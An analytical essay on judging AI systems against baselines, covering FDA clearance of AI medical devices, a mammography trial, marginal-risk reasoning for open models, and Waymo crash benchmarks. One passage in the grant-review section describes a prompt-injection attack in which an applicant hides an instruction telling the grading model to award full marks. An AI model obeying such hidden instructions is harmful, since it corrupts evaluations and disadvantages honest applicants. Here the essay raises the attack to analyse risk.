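Kim's main objection is that comparing two designs is very little help in predicting how a learned model will behave. The design of an ordinary device largely determines what it can do. A doctor can work out where a catheter is safe to use from its diameter and how much fluid it can carry. Conventional software is harder to assess, but programmers wrote each part for a reason and a reviewer can read it.

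A training program, not a person, produces the important part of a learned model by adjusting a huge set of numbers until the model's answers fit the training examples. People can rarely make sense of the finished numbers. The general design also reveals little about what a model does, because engineers have used the same type of network to recognize speech, classify neutrino collisions and interpret images.

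Even two models with the same design and training data can differ, as two experiments Kim cites show. Li and colleagues (2016) trained four networks of the same design from different random starting points. All four learned some of the same features, but some features in one had no counterpart in the others. In the other experiment, researchers repeatedly retrained a language model after randomly resetting only its final layer, and its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points. Kim therefore argues that for learned models, having the same technological characteristics as the predicate should carry no weight.

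A developer usually sets aside part of its data to check the finished model, but data from the same hospitals can share the same peculiarities. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) reviewed how 86 radiology systems performed on data from elsewhere and found that 70 did worse. Performance fell by 5% or less for about half of the systems, but by more than 20% for a few.

Kim also thinks the FDA's categories are too broad to reflect risk. Of the 1,247 devices on the list in 2025, only 16 were in Class III. Class II includes both a program that analyzes snoring and one that looks for signs of a stroke in the first six hours. The Therac-25 is in the same category as a clamp that holds a patient's head still. Harvey (2023), in *Is the 510(k) Pathway Robust Enough for the Era of AI?*, made a similar complaint about programs that sort urgent scans from routine ones. The FDA gives the same product code to software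 that looks for a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray and software that looks for a brain aneurysm.

The argument about design is convincing, because if two networks with identical designs can behave differently, a reviewer can't conclude much from the fact that their designs match. The evidence on retraining is less damaging. A manufacturer submits one finished model, and Kim himself notes that current medical models are "locked", so they stop learning once training ends. If that model finds 90% of tumors in a fair test, it doesn't matter that another training run would have produced one that finds 70%. The randomness of training becomes a problem when the manufacturer retrains the model and sells the result as an update.

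Under Kim's more modest remedy, an AI device could claim a predicate only if it performed at least as well as the predicate on recent data that its developer had not used for training. This would still compare the two products, but by their results instead of their designs. It would work well when both do the same task, but a program that only displays images has no detection rate to match. For an AI device with such a predicate, the FDA would need either a fixed standard, like the one it uses for bone screws, or a comparison with the radiologists who did the detecting before.

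His other proposals go further. One is to regulate medical AI like drugs, because regulators use trials to judge drugs, which often work in ways nobody fully understands. Another is to create an FDA center for medical AI.

### A petition for less review

While Kim wanted stricter review, the Australian company Harrison.ai asked for less. In an October 2025 petition, it proposed that manufacturers should not need a new 510(k) clearance for four types of radiology software, including programs that detect or diagnose possible cancers and programs that alert doctors to urgent scans. The exemption would apply only to manufacturers that already had clearance for a similar product, and they would have to monitor the software after sale and ensure that users were trained.

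The proposed 510(k) exemption for radiology AI would have extended reasoning by comparison from products to companies, so that a company with one cleared product could be trusted with the next. The FDA rejected it on April 1, 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency replied that a clearance compares one device with one predicate and doesn't show that the manufacturer is good at developing such devices, or even experienced at it. Skill at one task also may not carry over to another, because a program that finds suspicious spots needs different tests from one that judges whether a spot is cancer.

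The FDA reviewed every submission it had cleared over several years for one type of detection or diagnosis software. It had put each one on hold before clearing it, and the reasons always included problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the manufacturers already had a clearance for similar software.

The petition also claimed that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software worse, but the FDA disagreed. When a program marks a spot on a screening mammogram, an individual doctor often can't tell whether it is cancer without a biopsy, and so may be unable to recognize a false alarm at the time.

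Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the exemption. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) recognized that the petition had identified real problems but called its solution inadequate and potentially harmful. Harrison.ai answered in *Closing the AI innovation gap* that it had never meant to reduce safeguards, and that the gap between the US and other countries was hurting patients. The FDA's final order came on September 17 and kept all four types of software under 510(k) review, according to the Taiwanese news report *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* (康, 2026).

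Kim calls the 510(k) route a rubber stamp for untested AI. The FDA's account of its holds is probably the best available reply, since reviewers evidently read the tests and send inadequate ones back. The account is limited evidence, however, because it covers only one type of software and only submissions that the FDA later cleared. It also suggests that even experienced companies regularly submit inadequate tests.

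### Special controls and planned updates

In June, the FDA (2026) placed one type of machine-learning software, which takes measurements from medical images, in Class II with special controls that apply regardless of the predicate. PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools* summarizes these controls. The manufacturer has to describe the algorithm and its training data, test the software on independent data, and report objective measures of performance. The label has to include how uncertain the results are and when the software is known to fail.

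Controls like these answer much of Kim's objection, since they concern the learned model and not just its resemblance to an older device. But they cover only this one type of device, and by Kim's count, the five largest categories of AI device, which contain nearly half of all such devices, have no special controls relevant to AI. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, the FDA encourages manufacturers to validate their models and gives examples of how to do it, but Kim points out that the guidance sets no explicit standard for them to meet.

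Updates need a different solution, because a company may want to retrain a model several times a year. Since 2022, the law has expressly allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes what it intends to change, how it will test each change and what result it will accept. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can release those updates without a new submission. According to IntuitionLabs, the FDA finalized its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024, and one analysis counted 295 AI devices for 2025, of which 30 had a plan. In the second quarter of 2026, Innolitics found plans mentioned in the records of 12 of the 86 newly authorized devices.

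Kim doubts that these plans suit learned models, because even a trivial change in how a company retrains a model can alter its behavior drastically. But the FDA doesn't need to predict what retraining will do if the plan requires a good enough test afterwards. The version the company tests the update against matters more. Suppose a program finds 90% of tumors, and the plan accepts any update whose detection rate is at most one percentage point lower than that of the version it replaces. After ten updates that all follow the plan, the program could be finding only 80%. This would be predicate creep within a single product, and much faster than in hip implants. If the plan instead compares every update with the version the FDA originally cleared, the rate can never fall below 89%.

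If a company retrains its model 20 times and releases the version that scores best on the same 500 images, that version's score will be partly due to luck. Testing the chosen version on new images would fix this, but new images cost money and someone has to establish the right answer for each.

### Language models

Most of these devices do one narrow task. A program that can write a paragraph about a scan, or answer a doctor's questions about it, is much harder to match with a predicate. IntuitionLabs reports that a review of 1,016 FDA authorizations up to December 2024 found no evidence that any of the devices used a large language model. As of July 2025, FDA was encouraging manufacturers, in its online *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*, to mention such models in their public summaries so that a later update to the list could identify them.

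The FDA has not yet settled how to review these products. In August, it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images (FDA, 2026). In announcing the paper, the agency said that such devices "may introduce unique risks" compared with traditional software and other AI devices. If so, it is hard to see how they could be equivalent to an older predicate. But the paper asks for comments and sets no rules.

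Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that a program for detecting abnormalities on chest X-rays received 510(k) clearance in September. DeepHealth built it on a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, but like earlier products it marks suspicious areas on an image. Harrison.ai has gone further with software that drafts the radiologist's report. A company announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), says that the FDA granted the software this designation in November, which gives it priority in review but does not permit its sale.

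Other generative products may avoid FDA review. Discoveries in Health Policy (2025) quotes a news report that the agency now exempts some software that gives doctors a single recommendation, provided it meets the agency's other criteria. The change appears to let generative AI perform certain tasks, such as summarizing a radiologist's findings, without review. The manufacturer would not have to show the FDA that such a product was as safe as its predecessor.

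### A trial against two radiologists

For a hospital deciding whether to use AI, the relevant predecessor is often the people who do the job now, rather than a piece of software. Gommers and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for breast cancer screening in a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, published in *The Lancet*. In one group, radiologists used AI to help read the mammograms, and in the other, two radiologists read them without it.

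The researchers could detect mistakes that the grant readers' organization never sees, because a cancer missed at screening may show up before the next screening. With those cancers included in the total, radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for radiologists without it, and false alarms did not increase. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant.

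These figures seem hard to reconcile, because a large improvement in detection should leave far fewer cancers to appear later. The table shows what they imply for two groups of equal size, scaled so that 100 cancers appear between screenings in the group without AI.

| | Two radiologists | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 282 | 363 |
| Cancers that appeared before the next screening | 100 | 88 |
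| Share found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |

With AI, the radiologists found 81 more cancers, but only 12 fewer cancers appeared later. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have gone unnoticed until at least the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, so the rise in detection from 73.8% to 80.5% probably overstates the benefit to patients. Even so, the AI group did not do detectably worse on any of these measures, and interim results from the same trial showed a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload.

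This is much stronger evidence than a finding of equivalence, and it is rare. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) reports that researchers found evaluations of the effect on patients' health for only three of more than 1,300 cleared AI devices. Trials as large as the Swedish one for all 335 devices authorized in 2025 would need about 35 million patients, which is impossible, but few devices need a trial that large. Cancer screening trials have to be huge because most of the women screened don't have cancer. A few hundred stored scans with known diagnoses could give a fair estimate of how many strokes a detection program misses.

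However, testing a program on stored scans can't show how doctors will react to it. Kim cites studies in which AI advice improved doctors' decisions when it was right but worsened them considerably more when it was wrong. He also worries that doctors will use software for more than its cleared purpose. If a program only moves suspected strokes to the front of the queue, doctors who learn that it is usually right could begin to treat its output as a diagnosis, and they might then look less carefully at the scans it leaves at the back.

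The Swedish result also comes from one AI system, used in one way and compared with two radiologists, so it is weaker evidence about a clinic where one radiologist reads alone. Another company could sell a program cleared as equivalent to the one in the Swedish study, but nobody would know whether it found the same cancers until someone tested it.

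## Choosing the baseline for an AI system

A comparison can guide a decision only if the baseline is what people would otherwise have. The Swedish screening trial would therefore be a poor guide for a region where nobody reads mammograms now.

Marginal risk is the risk with the new system minus the risk under the baseline, so evaluators who agree about the new system can still reach very different estimates of marginal risk if they choose different baselines.

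Suppose the chance of some harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a city's hospitals, would be 1.0% a year in a world without AI. The models already on the market have raised it to 1.8%, and a new release will raise it to 2.0%. The marginal risk is 1.0 percentage point compared with a world without AI, but 0.2 points compared with the existing models. The developer could truthfully report either that the risk has doubled or that it has risen by about a ninth.

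Both figures are correct, but they suit different decisions. In guidelines for its economists, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2017) defines a baseline as the best assessment of "the world absent the proposed regulation or policy action". By that definition, the right baseline depends on who is deciding and what they can change. A developer deciding whether to release one model can prevent only the last 0.2 points, since the other models will be available anyway. A government deciding whether to restrict all such models could prevent up to 1.0 point, but less if people have already downloaded some of them.

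This is a problem for the argument from comparison, which needs a baseline that is both realistic and accepted. People may have accepted a risk of 1.0%, but the risk is no longer that low. The 1.8% is realistic, but it is the result of earlier releases, and nobody ever decided that it was acceptable. One developer's restraint may achieve little, since it would reduce the risk by only 0.2 points, but that is no reason to think that a risk of 2.0% is acceptable.

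### The baselines in use

Williams and colleagues list several baselines that evaluators use for frontier models. Adding the non-AI tools that people already have gives five main kinds of baseline.

| Baseline | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Existing non-AI tools | How much more a chatbot helps an attacker than a search engine does | Search engines now often include AI-written answers |
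| Human performance | Whether an AI system makes more mistakes than the staff who do the job now | The result depends on which people, and what help they have |
| The world at a fixed past date | How much risk has grown since 2023 | The baseline becomes less realistic every year |
| The developer's earlier model | Whether this year's model is more dangerous than last year's | Small increases can add up |
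| A competitor's model | Whether a rival already offers the same dangerous abilities | Outsiders know little about the rival's safeguards |

The last two are post-AI baselines, which move as models improve. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let the overall risk from AI grow exponentially.

A fixed date avoids that drift, but only if people agree on what the date includes. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* uses 2023-level technology as its example of a world without modern AI. Williams and colleagues instead mention comparing a new model with the models available in 2023. GPT-4 came out in March of that year, so a report that mentions only a "2023 baseline" leaves it unclear whether GPT-4 is part of the baseline or part of the added risk. *Risk thresholds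 for frontier AI* points out a similar ambiguity about whose models count, since a baseline with current AI systems might include the company's own or only those of its competitors.

Some researchers try to quantify risk in a world without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from scenarios in which nobody uses language models. It estimates each part of a scenario from historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgment, then estimates what the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes the same approach to cyberattacks, from phishing to espionage. It compares a baseline with no significant use of AI to a world in which every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI.

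The difference between those two worlds is probably close to the most risk that AI could add. Real attackers are somewhere in between, so the difference doesn't show how much risk a particular release adds today. The baseline will also become harder to estimate as AI-assisted attacks make up more of the historical record.

### Which humans?

If an AI system takes over people's work, those people are the natural baseline. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US standards agency, says that evaluators need some baseline of this kind but that it is hard to set one systematically, because AI systems do different tasks from humans and do them differently. A receptionist who books appointments may also notice that a caller sounds confused and ask a nurse to ring back. If the hospital counts only booking errors, the software that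 replaces the receptionist could look safer even though nobody now notices the confused callers.

The result can also depend on who is in the human baseline and what time and resources they have. A model might beat ten biology students who have an hour and no internet access, but lose to the same students if they have a week and a library. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, says developers should report how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another reference point, such as the scores of earlier models or the judgment of experts.

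A high score can be a reason to use a model or to restrict it, depending on what the test measures. Diagnosing illness better than doctors is a reason to use a model, and the evaluator wants to know whether it would replace people safely. But if a model beats virologists at solving laboratory problems, that may be a reason to restrict it, because the evaluator is then asking whether it would give a dangerous ability to people who lack it.

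Medicine also shows how easily people can overlook the best alternative. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* reports that Ezekiel Emanuel and Vinod Khosla argue in a *JAMA* commentary that AI alone may soon provide better care than either doctors or doctors working with AI. Ranji urges caution. Comparing only two of these three options can mislead. Suppose a doctor alone makes 10 serious errors per 1,000 patients, AI alone makes 7, and a doctor with AI makes 6. A hospital that compares AI only with unaided doctors will conclude that AI prevents 3 errors per 1,000 patients. But if the hospital could have given its doctors the same AI, replacing them causes 1 more error per 1,000 patients than keeping them and giving them the AI.

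*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) offers a way to find such intermediate options. Analysts divide a process into steps and estimate the risk of each step without AI. They then substitute risk estimates for AI in some of the steps, and finally in every step where AI is feasible. This could show, for example, that AI is safer at reading scans but worse at deciding whom to call back, so the best process would use AI only to read scans.

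### Openly released models

Marginal risk became prominent in AI policy through an argument about open-weight models. Anyone who downloads one can modify it and run it privately, and the developer can't take it back. By early 2024, critics worried that such models would help people create bioweapons, scams and disinformation. Defenders replied that much of the dangerous information was already on the internet.

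*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes an early policy brief that urged people to judge open models by their marginal risk relative to closed models or to technologies that already existed. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed this into a method with six steps, based on the way computer security experts analyze threats:

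1. Identify the threat, including who might carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish what already protects people against it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defenses.
5. Work out how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

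The third step is easy to forget. A model that writes convincing scam emails adds little risk if email filters catch them as reliably as human-written ones. The fifth step means that marginal risk can change even if the model doesn't, because defenders adapt and can use AI too.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically, to attack systems | Making sexual images of real people without their consent |
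|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states | Individuals or online groups, targeting people they know or public figures |
| 2. Existing risk | Attackers have long had automated tools for finding flaws | People used Photoshop and later face-swapping software; one bot made over 100,000 such images |
| 3. Existing defenses | Several layers of protection, and rewards for people who report flaws | Platforms can remove the images, but the software is everywhere |
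| 4. Evidence of added risk | No known case of successful malicious use of open models | Real cases of harm; non-experts can now make images of a chosen person |
| 5. Ease of defense | Fairly good, since defenders can use AI to find flaws first | Poor, since many models run on a laptop or phone, though platforms can act against distribution |
| 6. Main assumption | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools, and will use them | People will go on misusing models that are already out |

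They judged the marginal risk to be low in the first case and considerable in the second. This difference is a good argument for the method, because people who discuss "the risk of open models" as one thing would miss it. However, the verdict on software flaws dates from February 2024 and rested mainly on the assumptions that defenders would stay ahead and that better models would not dramatically change the balance. AI models have become far more capable since then, so the steps should be repeated before anyone reuses that verdict.

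They also assessed seven earlier studies, each of a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. For the fourth step, the comparison itself, four studies had no evidence and two had only some. A study of biological weapons did not compare the model's information with what was on the internet. A study of disinformation showed that AI made propaganda cheaper to write, but left out the cost of distributing it, which is probably much larger. Only the study of child sexual abuse material covered every step. It found, for instance, that realistic computer-generated images were still less than 1% of the material in the forums it examined.

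Kapoor and colleagues add that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed, but that these studies don't by themselves demonstrate an increase in risk. The studies don't show that open models are safe either. If nobody has compared a chatbot with a search engine, people don't know whether the chatbot is harmless or dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that the method doesn't weigh the benefits of releasing a model, or the drawbacks of not releasing it, against the added risk, and that it can't deal with dangers nobody has thought of.

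Another difficulty is that an open model usually doesn't replace anything. A hospital that buys a new scanner can throw out the old one, but when a developer publishes a chatbot, people can still use internet search. A chatbot that is no more dangerous than search can therefore still add danger. Suppose search enables 50 people a year to commit a certain fraud, and a chatbot would also enable 50. If they are the same 50 people, the chatbot adds nothing. If they are 50 others, who could never make sense of what they found through search, the number of frauds doubles. To tell these cases apart, evaluators have to compare what people can do with both tools with what they can do with search alone.

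### Comparing without right answers

The *MARIA* method is for cases where AI does replace something, but where nobody knows which of the old decisions were correct. Chen and colleagues give four reasons why the right answers may be missing:

- Nobody can know them. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns what that person would have done if released.
- They come too late. A supplier's fraud may take years to come to light.
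- They cost too much. Three experts could each spend five hours on every paper submitted to a conference, but no conference can afford it.
- The organization could collect them but doesn't, perhaps because it would rather not know how fair or accurate its staff are.

Evaluators using *MARIA* therefore look at what they can observe. They can test whether each system is predictable, for example by giving it the same document several times. They can measure its capability, including how often it agrees with human reviewers and how fast it works. They can also make systems compete in games, such as trying to persuade each other, though it is hard to see what winning would show about the risk of scoring grant applications badly.

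Chen and colleagues tried the first two kinds of test on document reviews, running each application through the AI ten times. They describe the results but give no numbers. The human and AI reviewers were each self-consistent, but they scored at systematically different levels. The AI was slightly more sensitive to rewording. It generally agreed with humans less than they agreed with each other, and using it changed how often a third reviewer had to step in. There were also signs of a mild shift in favor of large suppliers.

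These are useful to know before switching, but they mostly show that the AI is different. Lower agreement with humans counts as added risk only if the humans were right, and the method exists because nobody knows whether they were. Chen and colleagues suggest saving the few affordable expert checks for the most critical cases where the human and the AI disagree. That is sensible, but it means the method works best with a few of the expert checks it was designed to do without. Checking only disagreements would still miss mistakes that the human and the AI share.

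The case study also assumes that the AI brings no new kinds of risk serious enough to overwhelm the existing safeguards. But the paper mentions prompt injection, which might be such a risk. An applicant hides an instruction in the document telling the model to award full marks. Human readers would ignore the instruction or disqualify the applicant, so the organization couldn't use their record to estimate how often the trick would work on a model and would have to test for it separately.

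*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same research group, discusses how to include such comparisons in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One concern it raises is that many organizations rent a model from a supplier, who may change it without notice. An organization that compares an AI with its own reviewers in March could be using a different AI by June, and the comparison would then be out of date.

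### Safer per use, more harm in total

Chen and colleagues found that the AI also got through more documents in less time. Speed and low cost are often the main reasons for using AI. As with the grant applications, more use can mean more mistakes, and it can outweigh even a lower error rate:

total harm = harm per use × number of uses

Suppose people use an advice service 100,000 times a year and it makes 2 serious errors per 1,000 uses, or 200 a year. An AI version makes only 1 error per 1,000 uses, but it is so cheap and convenient that use grows tenfold, to 1,000,000. It then makes 1,000 errors a year, so there is five times as much harm even though each use is half as risky. Halving the error rate reduces total harm only if use less than doubles.

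Whether the world is worse off depends on what people would have done instead of the 900,000 extra uses.

| What the extra uses replace | Serious errors a year without the AI version | Serious errors a year with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 1,000 |
| The old service, at 2 errors per 1,000 uses | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Advice from strangers online, at 5 errors per 1,000 uses | 4,700 | 1,000 |

The company's customer data would look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, someone has to find out what the new users did before. The extra errors in the first row may still be worth accepting, because people without advice can also come to harm, which the table doesn't count.

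Harm from accidents is especially likely to grow with use. Williams and colleagues give the example of models that offer bad health advice, which reaches more people as the number of users grows. A developer that reports only errors per 1,000 answers can therefore show steady improvement while its model harms more people every year. The opposite mistake, counting injuries without counting uses, makes a popular product look dangerous, much as counting recalls alone did for 510(k) devices.

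### The case for comparing with a flawed status quo

The best argument for comparison is that the alternative to AI is rarely perfect. Tired doctors miss things, and overworked officials lose files. A regulator who rejects an AI system because it sometimes kills people may be choosing a process that kills more. NIST warns in its framework that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, and recommends basing the decision to deploy a system partly on its relative risks, costs and benefits. The Bandwidth reports that Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, already judges new AI tools against the current workflow. The group's chief health information officer has noted that clinicians sometimes make documentation errors about as often as the AI does.

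When a regulator refuses a safer replacement, the resulting deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can name the people it would have saved. Suppose that errors in some medical process kill 100 people a year, and that an AI system would reduce this to 60. A regulator who rejects it and waits three years for a system that would reduce deaths to 10 gives up 40 lives a year, or 120 in all. If developers would have built the better system just as soon anyway, the delay achieved nothing. If they built it only because of the refusal, it saves 50 more lives a year than the first system would have, and makes up for the delay in about two and a half years. The regulator's strictness may therefore be justified, but only if it leads developers to build safer systems than they otherwise would, or to build them sooner.

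Critics object that comparison turns a flawed status quo into the standard. In the same example, a system that kills 99 people a year would pass, even if its developer could have reduced that to 20 with a few more months of work. People may have accepted the old process only because nobody knew how to improve it, and that reason disappears once a better alternative becomes possible, which is when someone proposes a replacement.

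The objection is stronger still when the status quo is bad because other people are behaving badly. *marginal risk is bs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines a biology laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. A second, equally careless laboratory may well be a realistic part of the baseline, but its existence would not make the first laboratory's risk acceptable.

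Defenders of comparison can reply that it was only meant to settle whether to switch systems. If the choice really is between 100 deaths a year and 99, refusing the new system out of disgust with the old one means one more death a year. A regulator that uses comparison can also still ask for more. Other industries set limits that don't depend on what came before. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites a US aviation standard under which failures that prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. It also cites British nuclear regulators, who consider a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable. A health regulator could similarly accept the system that kills 60 people a year for now, on condition that deaths fall to 30 a year within five years.

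This reply works when a system replaces something and no better alternative exists. It doesn't help much with an open model that criminals can use alongside their existing tools, because the model doesn't remove any existing danger. It also fails if the hospital left a third option out of the comparison. For example, hiring a second person to check the work might have reduced the 100 deaths to 50 without AI.

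## Measured comparisons: driverless cars and biology experiments

Organizations that replace people with AI seldom know how often those people made mistakes. Driving is an exception, because police in every US state record crashes and the government estimates how many miles people drive. Researchers can use these figures to calculate a crash rate for human drivers and compare it with the rate for driverless cars. Researchers who study biological weapons have no such records, but they can create a baseline by running an experiment in which some people work without AI.

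### The crash record

The best record comes from Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area by the end of June 2026. The table gives crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, with a human benchmark for the same areas.

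| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Over that distance, Waymo's cars had about 180 crashes that injured someone, while average human drivers would have had about 1,020. If we treat the human figure as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%. The interval for serious crashes is wider, roughly 85% to 99%, because Waymo had only 3, compared with the 58 human drivers would have had.

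Waymo has an interest in looking safe, but it must report its crashes to the federal road safety agency, and it publishes the data so that outsiders can repeat the calculation. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier peer-reviewed comparison that found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. Waymo's mileage has since grown 38-fold and the estimate has hardly changed, so early luck can't explain it.

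An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers, reached a similar conclusion by another method. Driverless car companies reported far more crashes than human drivers do, because until June 2025 federal rules required them to report almost any contact. One report described a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. To account for this, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the description of every incident from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars, only 159 met that standard, even counting the doubtful ones. Of those, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

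Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places. That is 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

Waymo's advantage varies a good deal with the type of crash. These are its figures for crashes with an injury:

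| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of human drivers' injury crashes. Their share is high because other types of crash have fallen much further, but Waymo's cars still have about half as many rear-end crashes as human drivers do. Other drivers probably cause most of the ones that remain. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than they ran into the back of human-driven ones, though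 the interval for that figure just includes no difference.

### Building the human benchmark

The human side of the comparison takes more work than the Waymo side. Waymo's method makes four main adjustments:

- Road type: it leaves out freeways, because the benchmark has to match the roads its cars used.
- Place: it takes crash records from the counties where it operates, then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Dense areas generally have higher crash rates.
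- Unreported crashes: people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, by a federal estimate, so Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to make up for this. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags.
- Unit: it counts crashed vehicles, not crashes.

The last point is easy to get wrong. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A company that counts every crash its cars have is measuring the second rate. In 2022 Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so a benchmark of 1.9 would make driverless cars look much worse than they are.

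Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate of injury crashes would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%.

The choice of city affects the comparison more. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's own rates are similar in the two cities, at 0.67 and 0.56. Its San Francisco cars have 90% fewer injury crashes per mile than local drivers, but only 66% fewer than drivers in Phoenix. Waymo points out that a national average would be a poor benchmark for the same reason.

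Estimates of the human crash rate can differ widely even for the same city. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's estimate. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo's estimate reflects the streets where its cars drive most. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is about 47% below the lower benchmark, compared with 90% below the higher one. The 47% figure slightly understates Waymo's advantage, because its crash count includes minor injuries that a human driver might not have reported. The size of the advantage depends heavily on the benchmark, but Waymo's rate is lower than both.

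Neither study could remove every difference. Crashes are more common late at night, but the mileage data don't show when people drive. None of these cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on city roads that have been mapped in advance, so the record can't show how they would do on snowy country roads.

### An average driver or a careful one?

The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues say this compares the cars with how people actually drive, not with how well a person could drive, and that both comparisons are legitimate.

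A driverless car can be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than an attentive one. Imagine that sober, attentive drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles, and that drunk or distracted drivers, who account for a tenth of the miles, have 20. The average is 3.8. A driverless car with a rate of 3 would be 21% better than average but 50% worse than an attentive driver. Whether it made the roads safer would depend on which drivers it replaced. If it mostly took people home from bars, it could save many lives, but if it mostly carried people who would otherwise have driven to work sober, it would cause extra injuries.

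Waymo uses an attentive driver as a standard when it tests how well its cars avoid collisions. It can't easily turn that standard into a crash rate, because nobody records how many miles people drive while paying full attention. It also lacks public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers, who are arguably the people its cars replace most directly.

Insurance claims can be used to compare driverless cars with at least one group that does better than average, people driving new cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports an analysis of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles.

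| Benchmark | Reduction in property damage claims | Reduction in injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All human drivers | 88% | 92% |
| Drivers of the newest cars | 86% | 90% |

Based on these figures, drivers of the newest cars already had roughly 15% to 20% fewer claims than drivers in general. That difference is small next to Waymo's advantage, but a driverless car that was only 10% better than average would do worse than drivers of the newest cars. The newest cars also have driver assistance systems, some of which can brake on their own, so the human baseline is slowly becoming more automated.

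British law uses the stricter comparison. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer overall than they would be without such vehicles. The first test rules out a car that is only safer than the average driver, since that average includes drunk drivers. The second deals with total harm, which could rise even if each car drove well, because cheap robotaxis might put more traffic on the road. Regulators have no recorded crash rate for careful and competent drivers, so they will have to rely partly on simulations and judgment.

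### Why deaths take so long to count

Deaths matter most and are the hardest outcome to measure. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the fatal crash rate for US drivers at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, with no improvement since 2014. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. (Their figure is higher partly because it counts each driver in a crash separately.)

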